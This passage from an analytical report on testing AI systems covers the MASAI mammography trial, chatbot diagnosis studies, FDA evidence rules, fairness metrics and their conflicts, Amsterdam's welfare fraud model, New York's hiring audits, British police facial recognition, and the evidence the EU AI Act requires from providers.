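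Interval cancers are a better measure of the harm that screening fails to prevent, because they have usually caused symptoms and tend to be aggressive. The number of interval cancers would not fall if AI found only harmless cancers, and it would rise if letting one radiologist read most images meant missing dangerous ones.

The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading. The team decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. At the upper end of the confidence interval, there would be about one extra interval cancer for every 3,000 women screened.

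Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. If the true rates were those observed, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of confirming the difference. Even excellent software could not prevent every interval cancer. When Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined 119 Swiss cases in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, the radiologists found no sign of cancer on the earlier mammogram in 69% of them.

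Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Since the groups started out alike, around 65 of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden until the next screening or longer. Earlier treatment may prevent a dangerous cancer in some of those women, while others may have received treatment they never needed. Both kinds of detection raise sensitivity, so its rise from 74% to 81% does not show how many there were of each.

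The next screening round will provide better evidence. If AI found cancers early, the AI group should have fewer next time. If it found harmless ones, both groups should have about the same number. MASAI has not measured deaths, but the team plans to study the next round's results and the long-term rate of advanced cancer, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

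The results may also depend on the setting. The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine, in a country that recalls few women. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading to eliminate.

### When people do worse than the model alone

In MASAI, the software gave its output to specialists. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues studied users with no medical training. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, usually an internet search.

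When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. The first message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely. Many users then failed to pick the right condition from the models' suggestions, only about a third of which were correct. When two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly advised to seek emergency care, but the other was told to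 lie down in a dark room.

Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while people using it in that scenario scored below 20%. The team also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

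The study has two weaknesses. Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, and someone with a real headache might explain it more carefully or be too frightened to. The models are also old, because the team collected its data between August and October 2024. Newer models know more medicine, but a lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem in the study. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that 21 models, including GPT-5, reached the right final diagnosis in over 90% of written cases, about the same as the older models did alone in Bean's scenarios.

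*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the problem can be reduced. Between June 2025 and April 2026, this Google team randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a diagnosis, and their accuracy was about 28% higher on average. Doctors who read the same conversations were less accurate than the chatbot.

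This result suggests that good questions can draw out the symptoms that Bean's participants omitted. It does not show that users reach better conclusions, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses rather than what users understood or did. The study had no group without a chatbot. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a diagnosis from a clinician that could be used as the correct answer.

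Users' training also affects how much they gain from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model found the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students probably knew which details to enter and could recognise a plausible answer.

A tester must also use the product that patients use. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) points out that the same version of GPT may have different instructions, tools and safeguards in the ChatGPT app, ChatGPT Health and the API. Researchers often use the API because it is easier to automate.

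### Microsoft's simulated patients

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that starts with a short description of a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until it reaches a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right in 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

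This is a much harder test than an exam with all the facts in the question, and the system's lead is large. The comparison with doctors has also become fairer. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised the first version of the study for denying 21 physicians textbooks and help from colleagues. Access to textbooks and the internet matters a great deal, since physicians without them scored only 22%, according to *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor") (박, 2026). The same article cites TechCrunch's objection that hospitals would send such cases to specialists or a team rather than to a generalist.

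Both sets of cases came from past records, so the study is retrospective, even though the system had to gather its own information. The system did not have to get an accurate history from a confused patient, which is where Bean's participants and models failed. The journal also selects cases with interesting diagnoses, so they provide little evidence about how often the system would order needless tests for people with minor complaints. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

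Studies of live conversations are still small. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. By the zero-failure bound, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as 3%. The study also had no comparison group.

### What the FDA asks for

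The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not generally require a randomised trial for AI devices. Most reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. For software that reads scans, a test on stored images is often enough. New types of device with low or moderate risk go through De Novo review. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually involves clinical data.

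The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices asks makers to keep test data separate from training data and to report results for relevant patient groups. The agency can also approve some future changes to a device in advance. Some software never goes through this process. Hospitals adopted the Epic sepsis model without FDA clearance, and none of the three chatbots in Bean's trial was an authorised medical device.

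By July 2025, the FDA's public list contained more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined the public summaries of 903. Only 505 reported a clinical performance study. The summaries described 41 of those studies as prospective and 12 as randomised, so they reported a randomised trial for little more than 1% of the devices. Makers may have had other evidence that the summaries left out, but hospitals can't use it to choose a product unless they have access to it.

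*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) reports that 60 of 950 cleared devices had been recalled. There were 182 recalls in total, about 43% of them within a year of clearance. A recall can mean a software correction and does not necessarily mean that a patient was hurt. Most of the recalled devices had not been through a clinical trial, but this is weak evidence that trials prevent recalls, because few devices of any kind have been through one. The timing of the recalls is more informative, because silent running or a short prospective study could often catch faults that would otherwise appear within months of ordinary use.

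### Are trials too slow for software?

The MASAI trial took almost five years from the first participant to the final result, and by then a newer version of Transpara, the system it tested, was available. Developers of language models release updates much more often. The risk that a trial will describe an obsolete product is one argument for relying on test sets, which a developer can rerun overnight.

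Much of the delay, though, came from waiting two years for interval cancers to appear. MASAI recruited over 100,000 women in only 20 months because it was a pragmatic trial, one that takes place within ordinary care. It excluded almost nobody, the archive assigned the groups automatically, and a cancer registry supplied many of the outcomes. The trial also produced useful results before the two-year wait was over. After the first 80,000 women, a planned safety analysis found no drop in cancer detection, and The ASCO Post's *AI-supported screen reading vs standard double reading in mammography screening* reports that the trial therefore continued.

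Hospitals that already plan to adopt a system can introduce it one after another in random order. Suppose one hospital starts using the software and its detection rate rises from 5.0 to 6.5 per 1,000. If the rate at hospitals still waiting rises from 5.0 to 5.6 over the same period, the software's estimated effect is 0.9 per 1,000, not 1.5. A before-and-after comparison can't make this correction. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after screening clinics adopted AI, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, but other changes over the same years could explain part of the rise.

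Letting staff choose when to use the software can bias the comparison. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers more than 460,000 women in Germany. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, but they chose when to use it, so the two groups of mammograms may have differed from the start. The researchers can adjust for differences they recorded, whereas random assignment also deals with those they did not.

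A platform trial keeps running while products change. Researchers add new versions as new groups, drop poor ones, and compare them all with the same control group. With 50,000 people per group, testing three versions in separate trials takes 300,000 people, but a shared control group reduces this to 200,000. Breda and colleagues' study shows that a company can randomly assign thousands of app users to several versions of a chatbot within a year. A platform trial would add a group without the chatbot and track everyone's health.

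None of these designs can produce a two-year outcome in a month, so developers must still judge whether an old result applies to a new version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one on old Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 45.0% with the old version and 44.5% with the new one, so it is reasonable to expect that the new version would not lead to more interval cancers if radiologists used it in the same way. These results do not justify removing the radiologist, because MASAI never tested that.

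## Can a system be shown to treat people fairly?

A trial like MASAI shows whether a system helps people on average. That average can look good even if the system works badly for women, older people or an ethnic minority, so a check for fairness has to compare groups. The several ways of comparing them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

### Three measures

Suppose a city uses a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Each application either contains a serious error or does not, and the model either flags it or lets it through.

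The simplest measure compares how often the model flags people in each group:

selection-rate ratio = (share of group B flagged) / (share of group A flagged)

A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. In US hiring, where selection is a benefit, regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The ratio does not measure whether the model's decisions were right.

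A second measure compares error rates:

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

false negative rate = FN / (FN + TP)

FP is the number of correct applications the model flags, and TN is the number it lets through. TP is the number of faulty applications it flags, and FN is the number it misses. A model meets this standard only if each of the two rates is the same in every group.

The third measure, calibration, requires a score to mean the same thing for everyone:

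Pr(error | score s, group A) = Pr(error | score s, group B) for every score s

If the only scores are "flagged" and "not flagged", flagged applicants in every group must be equally likely to have made an error, and the same must be true of unflagged applicants.

### Why the measures conflict

In the example below, 50% of group A's applications contain errors, compared with 30% of group B's. These shares are the groups' base rates.

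| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Faulty applications: flagged / missed | 45 / 5 | 15 / 15 |
| Correct applications: flagged / let through | 30 / 20 | 10 / 60 |
| Share of applicants flagged | 75% | 25% |
| Errors among flagged applications | 60% | 60% |
| Errors among unflagged applications | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 60% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 50% |

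The model is perfectly calibrated, yet an applicant who made no mistake is about four times as likely to face an investigation in group A as in group B. To give group B the same error rates as group A, the model would have to flag 27 of group B's 30 faulty applications and 42 of its 70 correct ones. Only 39% of the flagged applications in group B would then be faulty, compared with 60% in group A, so the model would no longer be calibrated. It would still flag the groups at different rates, 75% for group A and 69% for group B.

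Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this conflict:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (the share of flags that are right) and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration is compatible with equal average scores across groups for people with the same true outcome only when the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The theorem covers scores with any number of levels, whether they come from software or human judges. Even perfect prediction does not equalise selection rates when base rates differ. If the base rates are 50% in group A and 30% in group B, a perfect model would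 flag people at those same rates. Calibration, equal average scores for people with the same outcome, and equal selection rates can therefore hold together only if the base rates are equal.

This conflict was behind a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova shows that both claims fit the data. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal PPVs and false negative rates would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

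The base rates may themselves be biased. Studies usually count someone as reoffending if the police arrest them again, so a group that the police watch more closely can have a higher recorded rate for the same behaviour.

A test can measure how far a system departs from each standard of fairness, but it cannot show which departure is worst. Equal false positive rates protect people who have done nothing wrong. Calibration matters to officials who use the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues note that without it, officials have a reason to treat the same score differently depending on a person's group. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. The choice of standard is ethical, and an authority should make it before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a developer can report whichever measure makes the system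 look best.

### What a proof of fairness covers

Formal verification can establish a different kind of fairness, which concerns individuals. *FairQuant* (2024) defines a classifier f as individually fair over a set of inputs X if

f(x) = f(x′) for all x and x′ in X that differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race

A verifier can check whether a protected attribute changes a network's decisions by analysing two copies of the network side by side. Both copies receive the same application except for the protected attribute, and a counterexample is a case in which their decisions differ. *Fairify* (2022) makes the search for counterexamples easier by dividing the inputs into regions and simplifying the network separately for each one. The paper tests this method on 25 networks.

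A proof of individual fairness covers even members of groups too small to test statistically, and it does not require knowing anyone's true outcome. But a developer can satisfy the property by leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs, and the remaining inputs may still reveal it. Suppose 80% of a minority and 20% of the majority live in one postcode, and a model rejects everyone who lives there. Changing the ethnicity on an application never changes the decision, so the proof succeeds, even though the model rejects the minority at four times the majority's rate.

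A stricter specification could also forbid the postcode from changing the decision. Other inputs, such as an applicant's school and previous employers, could still reveal ethnicity when combined, and some may be legitimate grounds for a decision. *CertiFair* (2022) uses a broader property, that all similar applicants must get the same decision, but someone still has to define "similar". The proof also doesn't show whether an equally accurate model would have decided differently about the same person. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out that verifying a model does not make it fairer. A developer who gets a counterexample still has to retrain or change the model.

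### How many people a comparison needs

Comparisons between groups rely on samples, and the smallest group usually limits what they can show. If a system selects 20% of a group in the long run, and a test includes 30 of its members, the 95% range for the measured rate is

0.20 ± 1.96 · √(0.20 · 0.80 / 30)

or about 6% to 34%. Even if the comparison group's rate is known to be exactly 20%, the selection-rate ratio could easily come out anywhere between 0.3 and 1.7.

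A system that treats this group like everyone else would therefore have a 26% chance of falling below the four-fifths threshold. With ten such groups, at least one would fall below it about 95% of the time. The test can also miss real discrimination. If the system's true selection rate for the group were only 12%, a ratio of 0.6, it would still have a 29% chance of passing. Narrowing the margin of error to four percentage points requires a sample of about 384 people from the group.

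Measuring error rates requires even larger samples, because each rate is calculated from only some of the people in a group. If six of the 30 applicants made errors, the false negative rate for their group is based on those six alone. Combining characteristics makes the groups smaller still. Two sexes and seven ethnic categories make 14 groups, and a test with 1,000 people may include only a few people from some of them.

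### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam spent several years trying to build a fair model, called Smart Check, to replace caseworkers' first look at welfare applications and decide which ones deserved an investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a mistaken flag harms the applicant. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The model did not use sex, nationality or age, so it would have been trivial to prove that changing these alone never affects its decision.

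Amsterdam gave journalists its welfare fraud model and ran tests for them on the city's own records. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the first version's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
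| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last one, because a larger share of its flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. The figures imply that, by the city's labels, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in this dataset deserved an investigation. The city admitted that these labels were partly subjective.

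The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. By this measure, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western applicants and less to those from non-Western applicants. They did the reverse among applications that had not deserved investigation.

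The correction almost eliminated the gap in the old data, but it widened the difference in how often a flag was wrong, as would be expected mathematically. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the correction made this worse. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, also warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women.

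In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people for investigation than the caseworkers had, and was not noticeably better at choosing whom to investigate.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a fair model would produce a gap of at least this size between the sexes about 8% of the time.

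The project manager wanted to keep testing for about another year, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with so much bias.

The process was still biased after the city stopped using the model. The city had measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which few organisations do before they introduce a model, and found that the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that the city simply went back to this process. His criticism is fair, but it is a weak argument for keeping the model, which had shown no advantage over the caseworkers in live use. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*,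 lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim from before the pilot that the model treats almost all groups more equally than caseworkers do.

### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission a yearly independent audit of software that plays a decisive part in hiring or promotion. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use such software.

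The audit calculates selection-rate ratios by sex, by ethnicity and by the two combined. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the tool produces scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss differences in who is selected. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is 1, even if an employer interviews only the top 5% and all of them are men.

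The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. The audits do not measure error rates or calibration, which would require knowing how rejected applicants would have performed.

Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits published by November 2024 and found that 53% reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit covered so many groups that some of those low ratios could be due to chance. The high ratios are not reliable either, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants, and several lacked it for most applicants. In the audits that published the number of these applicants, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all of them belonged to the group in question. That assumption is extreme, but the share was still 28% when the researchers assumed that applicants with missing details resembled the others.

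Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing meaningless ratios, but it often leaves no evidence about Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Auditors may also pool data from several employers, or use invented test data when they have too few real applicants. Some audits used scores from a random number generator, which provide no information about how the tool treats anyone.

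Few employers publish an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not have broken the law, which applies only if the software outweighs every other factor or overrules human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with a poor result also has a reason to keep it private, since a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more than the fine of up to $1,500 a day. The published audits therefore probably show better results than is typical.

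Enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The city's enforcement agency had examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. When the staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations but refused to look for violations that nobody had complained about.

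### Police facial recognition in Britain

South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and Edward Bridges challenged this in court. British public bodies must give "due regard" to eliminating discrimination. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached this duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The court did not find that the software was biased, and Bridges had not claimed that it was.

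The force had relied partly on an officer's review of 290 alerts, 208 of them false. The officer classed the people involved as "white north European" in 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones, and concluded he had seen no bias. But calculating each group's false positive rate also requires the number of people in that group who walked past without an alert, and the force deleted those people's data to protect their privacy.

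The missing number could reverse the conclusion. The percentages imply about 205 false alerts for white people and three for everyone else. If 1% of the people the cameras scanned were not white, the false alert rate for that group was about 1.4 times the rate for white people. If 10% were not white, it was about an eighth of the rate for white people. In either case, three alerts would be too few for a firm conclusion.

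The manufacturer said it had trained the software on a balanced mix of faces but kept the details confidential. The court found the confidentiality understandable but ruled that a public body cannot delegate its duty to a supplier. An operator and a police officer reviewed matches before anyone acted, but the court found that this was not enough because people also make mistakes when they identify strangers.

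Trials in public places still cannot settle whether facial recognition software is biased. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match. That overall rate is very low. But suppose 50,000 of the people scanned belonged to one minority and none was falsely matched. By the zero-failure bound, the false-match rate for that minority could still be 30 times the overall rate.

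Testers can learn more from faces whose identities they already know, because they can count correct rejections as well as false matches. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) discusses a London police pilot of face recognition on phones and cites research in which Black women had a false positive rate of 9.9%, the highest of any group. CaraComp sells face-recognition software. A rate like this depends on the match threshold and the number of faces in the database, so it does not apply to every police system.

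Human review has also proved unreliable. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the police inspectorate reported in November 2026 that software for searching stored images was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that they had to look for other evidence before acting on a match.

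The same month, the government announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A watchdog could require separate results for each group, at the threshold and watchlist size that the police actually use.

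## What evidence does the law ask for?

Amsterdam chose to look for bias, and in South Wales a court asked why the police had not. The EU's AI Act instead requires a company that sells a high-risk system to gather evidence. Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100, and employers interview the people with the highest scores. The Act calls the company the provider and the employer the deployer, and it places most of the duties on the provider.

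### Is the hiring tool high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. A provider can claim an exemption if its tool poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs into a standard format. A tool that scores applicants can't use this exemption, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, but those that claim the exemption have to document their reasons, and a national authority can later overrule them. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) puts the share of EU AI companies with high-risk systems at 10% to 20%, although the estimates it cites range from 5% to 33%.

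The other high-risk group is AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. Cars and aircraft have their own approval rules, and the Act's requirements apply to them only through changes to those rules. A braking system like SMIRK's would therefore not go through the steps below.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Under the original Act, they were to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late. According to Leaseurope, a trade association, stand-alone systems must now comply from 2 December 2027 and systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the stand-alone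 uses, so the December 2027 date applies to the hiring tool. If the tool is already on the market by then, the rules will apply to it only once the provider significantly changes its design.

### What the provider has to show

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A hiring tool, for example, might reject able applicants, score one ethnic group lower than another, or change its decision because of a CV's layout. The provider must also test the tool before selling it, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. These tests may include trials in real use, for which the Act has separate rules.

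The Act therefore requires thresholds but lets the provider choose them. One company might require that women's selection rate be at least 80% of men's and that 95% of applicants get the same result in ten repeated runs. A competitor might set these thresholds at 70% and 80%. Both would satisfy the wording of Article 9 if they could defend their numbers as appropriate.

Article 10 requires training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must fit the setting where employers will use the tool. Records from a bank's head office in Frankfurt would be weak evidence for warehouse jobs in Portugal. The provider must record where the data came from, how people labelled them and what it did to find and correct biases. The Act sets no minimum number of people from each group, so the provider decides whether 30 applicants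 from a minority are enough.

Testing for ethnic bias requires knowing applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law normally protects. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The Omnibus extends this permission to deployers, so an employer can now check the tool on its own applicants, who may differ from the people in the provider's data.

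Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the tool so that recruiters can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override it. The employer must assign the work to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act does not set a share of bad scores that recruiters must catch, nor does it explicitly require a trial to measure it. A provider could run such a trial cheaply by mixing 50 CVs with deliberately wrong scores into a recruiter's normal work and counting how many the recruiter corrects. Without a trial, the evidence consists mainly of an interface and a set of instructions, and Bean and colleagues' study of medical chatbots shows how badly people can use a system that performs well on its own.

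Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the tool's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article sets no minimum and prescribes no method, so a provider may rely on formal proofs, statistical tests or trials, as long as it can justify the result.

The choice of metric can matter more than the score. Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so a provider will probably measure how often its tool matches past recruiters' decisions. If those recruiters invited 10% of applicants to an interview, a tool that rejected every applicant would match their decisions 90% of the time. A regulator who saw only the 90% accuracy figure could not tell that the tool was useless.

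### Who checks the evidence?

The provider collects all of this in its technical documentation, which it must complete before the sale and keep for ten years. The documentation must describe the tests, explain why the metrics are appropriate, and give the tool's accuracy for the specific groups it is intended to be used on. It must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The Omnibus lets more small and medium-sized companies use a simpler version, according to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

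The next step is conformity assessment, which establishes whether the tool meets the requirements. Under Article 43, the provider of a hiring tool does this itself. It checks its own quality management system, compares its documentation with the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. It also registers the tool in a public EU database. No outside body examines the tool before employers start using it. The same is true of AI for education, credit scoring and most other uses in Annex III.

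Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the only systems in Annex III that may need outside assessment. The provider can assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, or official substitutes for them, that cover the requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. The notified body examines the documentation and can run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate. For systems meant for the police or immigration authorities, a public supervisory authority takes this role.

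For AI in products, existing product law determines whether an independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess the system. EU medical device law already requires this for most diagnostic software. A patient whose scan goes through AI software therefore has more independent checking to rely on than an applicant wrongly rejected for a job.

National market surveillance authorities can examine the hiring tool after it goes on sale. They can demand the documentation and the data, and in some cases the source code. A provider that breaks the high-risk rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. An authority can also order the provider to act when a system meets every requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

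A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. But if the tool keeps learning after the sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A provider therefore has good reason to describe future retraining at that assessment, along with the tests each new version must pass.

### How standards are meant to fill the gap

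Words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" leave a provider unsure what to do. Kilian and colleagues call the high-risk requirements "deliberately abstract", because EU product law normally states the goals and leaves the technical detail to standards. The European Commission asks European standards bodies, here CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. If the Commission is satisfied with the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. Using the standard remains voluntary, but authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the system does not comply.

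So far, one standard for the Act has completed this process: EN 18286, on quality management. It covers how a provider organises its work, assigns responsibility and controls changes. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July. The Commission then cited it in the Official Journal, and it became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard applies to the organisation, so following it creates no presumption that a particular hiring tool is accurate or fair.

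The table shows the latest listed stage of each main standard. In a public enquiry, national standards bodies and other interested groups comment on a draft.

| Subject | Standard | Latest listed stage | Cited in the Official Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026 | Yes |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry, May 2026 | No |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry, May 2026 | No |
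| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public enquiry, May 2026 | No |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 | No |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 | No |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project begun August 2026 | No |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project begun August 2026 | No |

The standards for accuracy and robustness, where a number would be most useful, are the furthest behind. The drafting committee originally combined the two subjects in one document, prEN 18229-2. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), a listing by Serbia's standards institute, shows a comment period on that version closing in January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date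 of the separate accuracy project, and DIN gives the same date for robustness.

### Thresholds or procedures?

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and requires a written test plan. An annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights. The draft would help a provider of a hiring tool choose and justify a limit on wrongful rejections, but it does not say what the limit should be.

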